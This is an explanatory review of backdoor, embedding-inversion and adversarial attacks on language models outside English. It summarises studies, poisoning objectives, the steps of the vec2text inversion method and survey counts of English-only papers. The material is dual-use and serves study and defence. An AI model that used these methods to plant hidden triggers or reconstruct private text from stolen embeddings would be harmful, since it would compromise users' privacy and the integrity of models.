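# Backdoor, Inversion and Other Attacks on Language Models Beyond English

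## The attacks, the languages and what counts as coverage

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to continue, classify or answer new text. Security research on these models studies how an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in one, reconstruct private text from the numbers it stores, or mislead it with altered input. Most of this work uses English, although the same models serve people who write in Hindi, Arabic or Yoruba. How far the findings hold for those people depends partly on what "studied in other languages" means, and the phrase is used in several ways.

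Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts that text well. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that pair instructions with good responses. Much of the training data comes from outside sources, including web pages, public datasets and volunteers who write or label examples.

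An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. The list is the same length whether the text is a short query or a paragraph, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Companies store embeddings in vector databases and search them by meaning. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a system finds the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to that of a user's question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

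### What the attacker can reach

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls and what they want. The same two criteria separate the three kinds of attack that matter most here. The victim model is the model or embedding service under attack.

**Backdoors** need access to some of the training data. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, a whole sentence or a topic. The attacker adds the trigger to a small part of the training examples and changes the answers on those examples to the ones he wants. The developer then trains on the mixture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadLingual*, write the goal as a sum that training pushes down:

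average error on clean examples (x_c, y_c) + average error on triggered examples (x_t, y_t)

Here x is an input and y is its answer; the attacker chooses every y_t. The first term keeps the model's behaviour normal on ordinary input, which hides the backdoor. The second trains the model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

An attacker needs access to at least some data, and studies differ in how much more access they assume. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, assume an attacker who can slip examples into one or two languages of an instruction-tuning dataset but cannot control the training. Wang and colleagues assume a dishonest provider who trains the whole model and then publishes it. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoor attackers must also control the test input to insert the trigger. That is true when the trigger is an odd string that no ordinary user would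 type, but it applies less well when users may supply the trigger unknowingly, as with a politician's name, which He and colleagues tried.

**Embedding inversion** means reconstructing a text, or much of it, from its embedding. The attacker has stolen embeddings and can query the model that produced them, which is the scenario in *Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines the attack formally. An encoder turns a text x into an embedding e, and the attacker looks for an inversion model that turns e into a text x̂ as close as possible to x. A perfect inverse does not exist in general, because two different texts can end up with the same embedding when the encoder pools the numbers for many words into one list.

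Early work recovered only a bag of words, meaning the words without their order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) set out to recover the full text, and the method it introduced, vec2text, is the basis of most later studies. The attacker first collects texts of his own, asks the victim model for their embeddings, and trains an inversion model on the resulting pairs. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) summarises what happens next:

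1. A first model turns the stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the victim model and gets its embedding back.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the wording of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the cosine similarity stops improving.

Because of step 2, the right to query matters as much as the theft. The language of the attacker's own texts also matters, because the stolen text may be in another. Training a new inversion model for each victim takes extra work, which *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) avoids with a single corrector that works across embedding models.

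**Adversarial examples** require control of only the input. The attacker alters a text slightly, for example by swapping characters or replacing a word, so that the model errs while a human reader still understands it. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines them more loosely, as modified inputs that make a deployed model misbehave. The stricter definition is worth keeping, but in multilingual work it requires someone who reads the language to check that the altered text still makes sense. What counts as a slight change also depends on the writing system. Swapping two letters, for example, is easy in German but impossible in Chinese, which isn't written with letters.

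Two other attacks come up less often. Membership inference determines whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training-data extraction uses chosen prompts to make a model reproduce parts of that data.

The literature uses the names of these attacks inconsistently. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security papers in natural language processing (NLP), divides attacks into adversarial, backdoor and data reconstruction, and puts embedding inversion in the last class. Vassilev and colleagues use "data reconstruction" to mean recovering a model's training data, and their glossary has no entry for embedding inversion. Their definition doesn't cover every embedding inversion attack, because the text behind a stolen embedding may never have been in any training set.

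### How researchers score an attack

Backdoor studies report three numbers, which an invented example can illustrate. A shop trains a model to label product reviews as positive or negative, using 10,000 reviews, 1,000 in each of ten languages. An attacker alters 50 of the Hindi reviews.

- The **poisoning rate** is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Here it is 5% of the Hindi data, or 0.5% of all the data.
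- The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the percentage of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the trigger goes into 200 negative Hindi reviews and the model labels 180 of them positive, the ASR is 90%.
- **Accuracy on clean inputs** is the percentage of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model still gets right. If this stays where it was before the attack, routine testing will not reveal the backdoor.

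The poisoning rate can correctly be stated as a share of one language's examples or of the whole dataset, but the two figures can differ a great deal. He et al. used equal amounts of data in twelve languages, so altering 20% of one language's examples altered only 1.7% of the whole. Rates from two studies can't be meaningfully compared unless the reader knows which figure each study reports.

The ASR also needs careful interpretation. If a clean model already mislabels 20 of those 200 negative reviews as positive, up to ten percentage points of the 90% have nothing to do with the backdoor. This matters more in languages that the model handles badly, where ordinary mistakes are common. It is also not always obvious what counts as success. For one attack, He and colleagues could check whether the response was a fixed sentence. For another, which was meant to make the model refuse reasonable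 requests, they translated all non-English responses with Google Translate and then used a model to judge them. An ASR for Thai obtained that way depends partly on how well Google Translate handles Thai.

Inversion studies mostly report how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. If the original reads "the patient takes insulin every morning" and the reconstruction reads "the patient takes aspirin every morning", five of the six words match, but the drug is wrong.

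Token F1 combines the share of reconstructed words that are right with the share of original words recovered. (A token is a unit of text, here a word.) Both are five out of six, so the score is 83%. BLEU, from machine translation research, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words. The reconstruction gets five of its six single words right, three of its five pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three runs of four. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes a root, so one wrong word in the middle of a sentence lowers the score sharply. On this sentence alone the score would be zero, which researchers avoid by pooling many sentences or smoothing the counts. BLEU also penalises output that is too short. ROUGE is a family of scores first used to evaluate summaries. It mainly measures how much of the original appears in the reconstruction, counted in words, short runs or the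 longest sequence of words in the same order.

None of these scores measures harm. The reconstruction above scores well on token F1 even though it gets the one sensitive word, the drug name, wrong. A clumsy paraphrase that named the right drug would reveal more sensitive information but get a lower score.

Scoring has two more problems outside English. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a separate program has to decide where each word ends, and Chen and colleagues used different programs for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hebrew. Small differences in score between languages may come from the word-splitting. Also, a reconstruction in the wrong language scores close to zero even if it conveys the meaning. Producing text in a language other than the intended one is called language confusion, and Chen and colleagues show an inversion model trained on German reconstructing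 Arabic texts as more or less coherent German. They therefore also report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and reconstructed texts, which does not require matching words.

### One model, many languages

A monolingual model, such as AlephBERT for Hebrew, is trained mainly on one language. A multilingual model is trained on many; mT5, which Chen and colleagues use to build their inversion models, covers about a hundred. The distinction isn't sharp, because models trained mostly on English can often handle other languages. For example, He and colleagues call Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma "English-centric" but attack them in twelve languages.

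Multilingual models tend to represent sentences with the same meaning as similar internal vectors, even when the sentences are in different languages. This similarity emerges in training because the model uses one set of parameters for all its languages. Predicting text about rain or prices requires much the same knowledge in Spanish as in Hindi, so training favours parameters that serve both. Translated texts in the training data also help the model match the languages, as do names, numerals and loanwords that several languages share. Developers of multilingual embedding models often strengthen the similarity deliberately by training on pairs of translations, so that users can search in one language and find answers in another.

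This shared representation makes multilingual models useful, and it is also the main reason to expect attacks to spread across languages. Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) argue in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* that if a model places equivalent words from different languages close together, a link it learned between a trigger and a wrong answer in English may also hold for Spanish input, even though no Spanish example was poisoned. The overlap is only partial, because a model that answers Spanish questions in Spanish must keep some record of which language it is processing. Wang and colleagues exploit that remaining difference by using the language itself as the trigger, so that German speakers, for example, get biased answers while everyone else gets normal ones.

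Two properties of languages that recur in the studies are family, a group of languages with a common ancestor, and script, a writing system. A language's family doesn't determine its script. Hindi and Urdu are close relatives written in different scripts, and Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew letters. Studies of attacks use "family" loosely, which can make their coverage look broader than it is. Beniwal and colleagues count Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan as three families, but linguists treat them as branches of one family, Indo-European, which includes all six languages in the study. Chen and colleagues cover a much wider range, with 20 languages in 12 scripts, including Turkish, Korean, Amharic and Meadow Mari.

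A low-resource language has little digital text and few language tools, though it may have many speakers; Javanese has tens of millions. The term is also relative. Chen and colleagues could gather a million training samples for German but only 600,000 for Hindi, which most people would not call a small language. According to He and colleagues, scarcity is itself a security problem, because the filters that clean training data work best for well-resourced languages, so poisoned text in other languages is more likely to get through.

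### Four meanings of "beyond English"

A paper that reports results in Hindi may have done any of four things.

- **An attack on a model for one other language.** Chen and colleagues' inversion of AlephBERT embeddings in Hebrew is a clear instance. It shows that the weakness is not peculiar to English models.
- **The same attack repeated in several languages**, or a multilingual attack. Chen and colleagues trained a separate inversion model for each of twelve languages. Work of this kind allows comparison between languages, but the attacker needs data in every one of them.
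- **An attack that crosses from one language to another**, or a cross-lingual attack. He and colleagues poisoned one or two languages and tested the others. Here an attacker can harm speakers of a language in which he has prepared nothing.
- **A defence tested outside English.** He and colleagues also ran four published defences on a poisoned model and reported the results language by language.

One paper can do several of these, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. A count of languages does not show which of these a paper has done. Lent and colleagues recorded the languages of the datasets in each paper they surveyed, and found English in nearly all the papers. Such a record is the same whether an attack was repeated in each language or crossed from one language to another.

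The hard cases mostly concern triggers. When an English trigger word appears in a Hindi sentence, the language of the poisoned training examples determines whether the attack is cross-lingual. It is cross-lingual if those examples were in English, but if they were in Hindi, the attack is within Hindi and happens to use a foreign word. Beniwal and colleagues ran both versions, poisoning each of six languages in turn and testing every resulting model in all six. One of their triggers, the string "cf", hardly belongs to any language, and they also tried it spelled out in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

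The trigger's language can also differ from both of the others. In one experiment, He and colleagues inserted an English sentence into Spanish and Indonesian training examples and then into test inputs in twelve languages. For the ten languages they had not poisoned, this was a cross-lingual attack, but an easy one, because the model could simply recognize a familiar string of characters. In their main experiments, they translated the trigger into each test language, so the string was new to the model and the backdoor could activate only if the model connected the translation with the original. Results with translated triggers are therefore much better evidence that shared representations transfer a backdoor between languages.

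*CL-Attack* (2024) describes a "cross-lingual trigger", but the name is misleading. The trigger is a mixture of languages within one text, for instance English and Chinese, and text in a single language is not supposed to set it off. The attack does not transfer from one language to another, so it belongs with those that stay within the languages the attacker prepared. So does the language-as-trigger attack of Wang and colleagues, which they repeated with 15 languages. If that attack spread to other languages, it would count as a failure, because speakers of those languages would start to notice.

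## How many attack papers test languages other than English

Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model attacks and defences. Eight of them test a natural language other than English. The survey is mainly about research ethics, such as whether researchers discuss how criminals might misuse their work and whether they warn companies before publishing. Lent and colleagues also recorded languages, among other details. They published their notes on every paper, so others can recount the languages by attack type, by year, and by whether a paper proposes an attack or a defence.

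### How the authors chose the papers

All 80 papers come from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which holds the papers of the main NLP conferences and their workshops. The search combined "security" with each of five terms, "adversarial", "backdoor", "data recreation", "inversion" and "instance encoding". (Instance encoding means disguising texts, or their embeddings, before sharing them.) The terms "attack" and "defense" were left out to avoid influencing the results. Papers were kept if their titles were obviously relevant, and abstracts were read where the title left doubt. A first round in January 2024 produced 60 papers from 2019 to 2023, and a second in November 2024 added 20 papers from that year.

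The authors recorded the languages named in each paper's description of its experiments. Where the description named none, they inferred the language from the paper's scope, having observed that papers covering more than English tend to say so clearly. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in LLM safety research. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, they report that the word "English" never appears in 50.6% of the English-only papers they reviewed, whereas every paper on other languages names them. A paper that doesn't mention its language is therefore almost certainly about English.

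Lent and colleagues also estimated how much of the field their sample covered. They started from 11 widely cited papers on language models and used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect the 223,078 works that cite them. They kept the works with "secur", "attack" or "defen" in the title or abstract, which left 2,782. About 200 of these had appeared at the main ACL venues, including 70 of the 80 sampled papers, so they concluded that they had covered more than 35% of the security papers at these venues.

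That sample is large but not necessarily typical. The papers were picked from search results sorted by relevance, not at random, and there was no check on whether the missed papers use the same languages as those found.

### English in 97% of papers, English alone in 90%

The survey reports that 97% of the papers, or 78 of 80, include English. Six of those 78 also test another language, so 72 papers, or 90% of the total, test English alone.

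| Attack type | Papers | English only | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 33 | 28 (85%) | 5 |
| Backdoor | 33 | 32 (97%) | 1 |
| Data reconstruction | 14 | 12 (86%) | 2 |
| All | 80 | 72 (90%) | 8 |

Three of the 72 also deal with programming languages, which are not counted here. The attack types are approximate because the authors classified each paper by the search term that found it. The eight exceptions are listed below.

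- **Adversarial attacks.** Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2021) built a toolkit for generating adversarial examples in English and Chinese. Zeng and Xiong (2021) attacked machine translation using English, Chinese and Japanese, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues (2024) did so using English, French and German. Cao and colleagues (2023) worked on Tibetan alone, and Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) on Arabic alone.
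- **Backdoors.** Jun Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked multilingual machine translation, using English, Javanese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil.
- **Data reconstruction.** Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) inverted embeddings of English, French, German and Spanish text. Lin and colleagues (2024) used XNLI, a ready-made dataset in 15 languages including English.

Three of the eight papers are about machine translation, which requires a second language whether or not the researchers are interested in security outside English. None of the other five is about backdoors.

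The two papers without any English, on Tibetan and Arabic, both appeared at workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference. If Lent and colleagues had left out workshops, they would have found English in every paper. Yong and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety research, where 25% of the papers on a single non-English language appeared at workshops, compared with 17% of the English-only papers. They suggest that such work may be harder to get into prestigious conferences, or that workshops are better places for new research areas.

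Lent and colleagues classified each paper's main contribution as an attack, a defence or both, judging by its title and abstract. All 30 defence papers test only English. The eight papers that test another language are therefore among the 50 that contribute an attack, with or without a defence, so 16% of attack papers test a language other than English. These figures may miss some testing of defences in other languages, because they do not count defences that appear only in the body of an attack paper.

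The share of papers that test a language other than English rose from 5% in 2019–2023 (3 of 60) to 25% in 2024 (5 of 20). If these eight papers were spread randomly among the 80, five or more would fall in 2024 only about 2% of the time. The rise is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, because one paper more or fewer would change the 2024 share by five percentage points. The circle of researchers is small. Chen, Lent and Bjerva, who wrote one of the five papers from 2024, are also three of the survey's six authors.

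### Sixteen languages with one paper each

The 80 papers together cover 22 natural languages. English appears in 78 papers, Chinese, French and German in three each, and Arabic and Spanish in two each. The other 16 languages appear in one paper each.

Two papers account for 14 of those 16 languages. Nine (Bulgarian, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese) are included only because Lin and colleagues used XNLI, and five (Javanese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil) come from the backdoor study of machine translation. Japanese and Tibetan come from one paper each, and the Japanese paper also covers English and Chinese. If Lin and colleagues had used an English dataset, the total would have been 13 languages, and without the translation study as well it would have been eight.

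Such a total mostly reflects which datasets were convenient, and it hides how little anyone knows about a particular language. For Hindi, the sample contains no backdoor or adversarial example studies, only one data reconstruction paper that also covers 14 other languages. Yong and colleagues write that safety researchers, too, usually study non-English languages "in herds". Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one of the papers they reviewed, alongside about 30 other languages. Such broad studies are useful for comparing languages, but they rarely have room to examine what is peculiar to one of them.

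Lent and colleagues judge that only one paper in their sample, the Tibetan one, engaged with a truly low-resource language. They cite Tibetan's relatively few speakers (about six million), the efforts under way to revitalise it and its sensitive political situation. These reasons concern the community's position more than the amount of digital text. If "low-resource" instead means having little text and few tools, Javanese also has a good claim, as does Swahili, which Yong and colleagues call under-resourced and which is in the sample through XNLI. The count would then be three papers, but two of them include the low-resource language as one of several.

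### Counts from research on LLM safety

Security papers are a small part of the literature on the safety of large language models (LLMs), which also covers toxic output, social bias, false statements and jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Several groups have counted the languages that papers in this wider field study.

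Yong and colleagues reviewed papers from ACL conferences and workshops. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counted public datasets for testing or improving safety. Two other reviews cover only work beyond English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined multilingual safety studies, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on such languages, especially African ones.

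| Count | What it includes | Years | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 papers on attacks and defences | 2019–2024 | 72 (90%) |
| Yong and colleagues | 218 papers on LLM safety | 2020–2024 | 169 (78%) |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open safety datasets | 2018–2024 | 113 (78%) |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 43 papers on multilingual safety | 2021–2025 | Left out by design |
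| Lemofouet and colleagues | 50 studies of low-resource and multilingual safety | 2021–2026 | Left out by design |

Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety" and found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They read these by hand and discarded the 28% that had nothing to do with LLM safety. To test consistency, pairs of annotators separately labelled subsets of 20 papers, and their lists of languages overlapped by 96% on average. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. English-only papers were the most common in every subtopic, most clearly in jailbreaking and alignment (training a model to follow its developers' intentions). There was almost no multilingual work on privacy, which includes the leaking of training data.

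The share of safety papers that cover only English barely changed between 2021 and 2024. It was 73% in 2021, 85% in 2022, 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. (The figure for 2020 was 86%, but that year had only seven papers.) Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is growing, which is true in absolute terms, since English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. That gap widened because the whole field grew, with safety research outside English growing about as fast as safety research in English.

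Before 2024, 95% of the security papers in Lent and colleagues' sample were English-only, compared with 78% of the safety papers. In 2024 the shares were almost the same, at 75% for security and 77% for safety. Only 20 of the security papers are from 2024, so this could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with attack research having been slower to start moving beyond English.

Röttger and colleagues compiled a list of 144 safety datasets, with a cutoff of 17 December 2024. They published 44 on a website, added 51 that researchers suggested, and found another 49 by following references. Of the 144, 113 are in English alone, ten in Chinese alone, and one each in Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. English is therefore present in 129 datasets, or 90%, and alone in 78%. The 97% reported by Lent and colleagues also measures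 the presence of English, so comparing it with the 78% rather than the 90% would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two fields.

One dataset also accounts for most of the language coverage. It covers 106 languages, all machine-translated from English, while the other 143 datasets cover 31 languages between them. Krasnodębska and colleagues report a total of 111 languages, but one of the datasets they reviewed covers 107 of them. Only 7.7% of their datasets include any language from the group with virtually no digital text.

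Neither of the 2026 reviews can be used to estimate the share of papers that test only English, because both were designed to find work in other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues also left out most papers on a single language. Only 30% of the datasets they examined are explicitly described as containing adversarial examples, which in this literature generally means jailbreaks and similar manipulative prompts.

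Lemofouet and colleagues collected about 1,500 records from three academic databases and cut them to 242 by removing duplicates and applying an automated keyword filter. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then screened these against their criteria and kept 70, from which the researchers chose the final 50 themselves. They report that none of the papers the model rejected proved useful when checked. The risks they describe are jailbreaks, mixing languages in a prompt, fine-tuning on a new language, and harms specific to a culture. Backdoors and embedding inversion are not among them, so this count, the most recent of the five, adds almost nothing to the tally of attacks that matter here.

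Combining the five counts into one figure would be wrong because they cover different things and overlap. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for instance, took 19 candidate papers from the references of Röttger and colleagues, and a paper that presents a dataset could enter one count as a paper and another as a dataset. The exclusion of English would distort the combined figure most. Adding the 50 studies of Lemofouet and colleagues to the 80 of Lent and colleagues would lower the English-only share from 90% to 55%, even though no additional attacks would have been tested in other languages.

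The dataset count would also miss most of what security researchers use. Röttger and colleagues exclude datasets that test general language understanding, so they would leave out XNLI, which accounts for nine of the languages in the security sample.

### What the sample leaves out

The count of eight papers in 80 covers only part of the field. Of the 2,782 security papers that Lent and colleagues found by following citations, only about 7% had appeared at the main ACL venues. The rest include preprints and papers from machine learning and computer security conferences. This total is a rough estimate, because a paper could qualify merely by citing a well-known language model and using the word "attack", but much relevant work clearly lies outside the Anthology.

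It is unclear whether that work is more or less English-centred. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they believed these were more linguistically diverse than the large machine learning conferences. If they are right, a wider sample would contain a higher share of English-only papers. But the sample omits some of the most extensive multilingual attack studies. Lent and colleagues cite the 12-language backdoor study by He and colleagues and the 20-language inversion study by Chen, Biswas and colleagues in their discussion, although neither is among the 80. They excluded preprints, and the inversion study was published at a general AI conference.

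The search terms narrow the sample further because they omit membership inference, training-data extraction and jailbreaking. Papers on these subjects could be included only if they matched another term. Papers that didn't use the word "security" were also less likely to turn up.

The sample also lacks research published in languages other than English. This could matter most for Chinese. Most of the research in the sample comes from institutions in Asia, yet only three papers test Chinese, and a mainly English-language archive will not include what researchers publish in Chinese for Chinese readers. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their review, which includes only studies written in English.

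Companies may test their models without publishing a paper. Yong and colleagues looked at top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and found 24 whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the 24 support a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports describe multilingual safety training and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). Some developers may do this work without reporting it, so this is weak evidence about what they test, but it gives no reason to think that companies are doing the non-English testing missing from published papers.

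Finally, the sample ends in November 2024, so it misses *BadLingual* and *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, two 2025 papers that test backdoors in several languages. The 2024 figures suggest that more such papers would follow, but the two newer reviews can't be used to confirm this because they count safety studies. The 90% figure describes ACL security research up to late 2024 and is probably too high for later work.

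## Recovering text from embeddings in other languages

The first study to invert embeddings in several languages came out in 2024. Two of its authors, Yiyi Chen and Johannes Bjerva of Aalborg University in Denmark, later co-wrote the twenty-language study and the papers on ALGEN and LAGO, two attacks that need less training data. Much of the evidence on other languages therefore comes from one group.

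### How vec2text searches for a text

The starting point is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush published in 2023. It looks for the text whose embedding points as nearly as possible in the same direction as the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the victim model, and φ(x) is the embedding it returns for a candidate text x. The function cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and argmax picks the x for which it is highest. That x is x̂, the attacker's reconstruction.

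The attacker cannot try every candidate, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^143 different texts of 32 tokens. The attacker therefore relies on the base model and the corrector to propose good candidates.

Chen, Biswas and colleagues write the base model's training goal as

θ = argmax_θ E_{x∼D} [ p(x | φ(x); θ) ]

where D is the attacker's own collection of texts, E is the average over that collection, and θ stands for the base model's parameters. The term p(x | φ(x); θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the right text x when it receives that text's embedding. Training pushes this probability up.

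The corrector then revises the guess:

p(x(t+1) | e) = Σ_x(t) p(x(t) | e) · p(x(t+1) | e, x(t), ê(t))

Here t is the step number, x(t) is the guess at step t, and ê(t) is the embedding of that guess. The last factor is the corrector's probability for each possible next guess. The sum is over all possible previous guesses, each weighted by its probability.

Nobody can compute that sum in full, so the attacker uses beam search, which keeps only a few of the best guesses at each step. The Aalborg researchers mostly kept eight guesses and ran 50 steps. Going to 100 steps doubled the running time but hardly changed the scores.

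One reported example is the headline "ford urged to recall 1.3 million suvs over exhaust fumes". After one correction, the attack produced "ford urged to recall fumes from 1.3 million suvs", with most of the right words in the wrong order. After the fifth, the only mistake was "of" instead of "over", and the sixth reproduced the headline exactly. An exact copy should have a cosine similarity of 1, but the reported figure is 0.9653, slightly lower than for the wrong guess before it. The word scores are therefore safer evidence than the cosines.

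Vec2text also works on current commercial models. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, and 24.5% of general ones. These test sets differ in subject, not language.

### Four European languages

Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024), in *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, tested vec2text on English, French, German and Spanish. They attacked multilingual-e5-base (ME5), an open embedding model that covers about a hundred languages. They built the attack models from T5, a Google language model that covers only a few languages, all in the Latin alphabet. This limited which languages they could test, because a model that wasn't trained on Cyrillic or Devanagari can't generate text in those scripts.

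The attacker's texts came from MTG, a collection with the same content in each language. The researchers left out its Wikipedia part, because T5 and ME5 had already been trained on it, and split the rest into 3 to 5 million sentences per language. They trained one attack model for each of the four languages, and a fifth on 1.25 million sentences from each, to represent an attacker who doesn't know which of these languages the stolen texts are in. Each test used 500 texts of 32 tokens.

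| Language | BLEU, one-language attack | Exact copies | BLEU, four-language attack | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.5 | 12.0% | 32.0 | 7.4% |
| French | 74.5 | 54.4% | 73.0 | 49.6% |
| German | 69.5 | 47.4% | 54.1 | 29.6% |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 65.0% | 77.7 | 56.8% |

The corrector produced almost all the exact copies. The base model alone scored between 12 and 23 BLEU in the one-language attacks and recovered at most 1.6% of the texts exactly.

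English text was the hardest to recover, although its attack model had the most data. Chen, Lent and Bjerva tested whether the other languages were easier because translated text tends to be plainer and more predictable than original writing. They translated the English test texts into another language and back, and found no sign of such an effect. Length may also play a part. If T5 splits Spanish words into more pieces than English words, 32 tokens hold fewer Spanish words, so there is less to recover.

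When the attacker didn't know the text's language, BLEU scores fell by only 1.5 points in French and 2.3 in Spanish, but by about 15 in German and 16 in English. Some of that drop may come from the smaller amount of text per language. The researchers had enough computing power for only one training run per model, and the slowest run took eight days on four graphics processors (GPUs), so they couldn't tell how much the scores vary by chance. They also tried Finnish and Hungarian, where reconstruction was worse.

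### Twelve languages compared

Chen, Biswas and colleagues replaced T5 with mT5 to go beyond the Latin alphabet. Their 20 languages belong to eight families, counting Germanic and Indo-Aryan together as Indo-European. They trained attack models for 12 of the languages and report reconstruction scores only for those. They used the other eight (Amharic, Finnish, Hungarian, Korean, Maltese, Meadow Mari, Sinhala and Yiddish) to test models trained on other languages. To limit harm, they deliberately did not train attack models on small languages such as Yiddish and Meadow Mari.

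The attacker had 600,000 texts for each of the four Indo-Aryan languages and a million for each of the others, all from CulturaX, a large collection of web text. The victim model was again ME5, and the test set had 500 texts per language.

| Language | Script | BLEU, first guess | BLEU, after 50 steps | Token F1, after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 30.7 | 44.5 | 65.7 |
| Mongolian | Cyrillic | 28.2 | 43.6 | 64.7 |
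| German | Latin | 25.9 | 31.4 | 61.9 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 20.9 | 25.0 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | Latin | 18.2 | 24.5 | 50.4 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 17.3 | 22.9 | 48.2 |
| Gujarati | Gujarati | 18.7 | 22.4 | 48.2 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 19.1 | 22.3 | 55.8 |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 14.8 | 18.8 | 45.1 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 16.7 | 17.5 | 29.2 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Punjabi | Gurmukhi | 31.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

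These embeddings may leak more of the original text than those of a real service. A model processes text in layers, and the early layers keep more of the exact wording. The researchers averaged the first and last layers because this made the attack work best, but an attacker who steals embeddings from a service can't choose which layers it uses.

The abstract describes Arabic-script, Cyrillic-script and Indo-Aryan languages as particularly vulnerable. The scores support this for Cyrillic, with Kazakh and Mongolian 12 points ahead of German, the next language. But with only two Cyrillic-script languages, the alphabet may not be the reason. For example, web text in smaller languages may come from fewer sites and repeat more stock phrases, which would make it easier to guess.

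The scores for Arabic and Urdu alone don't support the claim about Arabic script, since both are below German and Turkish falls between the two. The claim depends on a further experiment in which the attacker trained one model on both Arabic and Urdu. This raised Urdu to 50.1, but Arabic reached only 28.7. A model trained on German and Turkish together scored 37.7 on German and 33.3 on Turkish.

The Indo-Aryan languages are harder to judge, because their attack models were trained on 40% less text. Hindi, Gujarati and Urdu are in the middle of the table and might have scored higher with a million texts. They still scored higher than Hebrew, Chinese and Japanese, which had more training text.

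The score that makes Japanese look safest is doubtful. The study counts an average of 17.3 words per test text in German, 5.8 in Chinese and 2.9 in Japanese. A Japanese passage of 32 tokens would normally contain many more than three words, so the program that split the text probably treated long strings as single words. One wrong character would then make a whole string count as a miss.

### What a second language adds

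Chen, Biswas and colleagues also trained attack models on pairs of languages. Some pairs share only a script, and others only a language family. Extra training text might help regardless of its language, so they added control pairs that share neither. The table gives the final BLEU score for each language on the left, first for training on that language alone and then for training with each partner.

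| Language | Alone | Partner from the same family | Partner with the same script only | Partner with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 22.9 | Hebrew 25.6 | Urdu 28.7 | |
| Urdu | 25.0 | Gujarati 33.0, Hindi 32.8, Punjabi 31.4 | Arabic 50.1 | Turkish 31.8, Kazakh 0.0 |
| Hindi | 22.3 | Punjabi 28.9, Gujarati 28.7, Urdu 27.9 | | Turkish 28.6, Kazakh 24.0 |
| Gujarati | 22.4 | Urdu 30.3, Hindi 29.5, Punjabi 24.2 | | Kazakh 29.8, Turkish 28.2 |
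| Punjabi | 0.0 | Gujarati 52.9, Hindi 50.8, Urdu 30.9 | | Kazakh 46.7, Turkish 25.4 |
| Kazakh | 44.5 | Turkish 49.9 | Mongolian 52.4 | Gujarati 38.2, Hindi 36.6, Punjabi 34.5, Urdu 0.0 |
| Turkish | 24.5 | Kazakh 33.6 | German 33.3 | Hindi 25.6, Gujarati 24.3, Urdu 24.0, Punjabi 23.5 |

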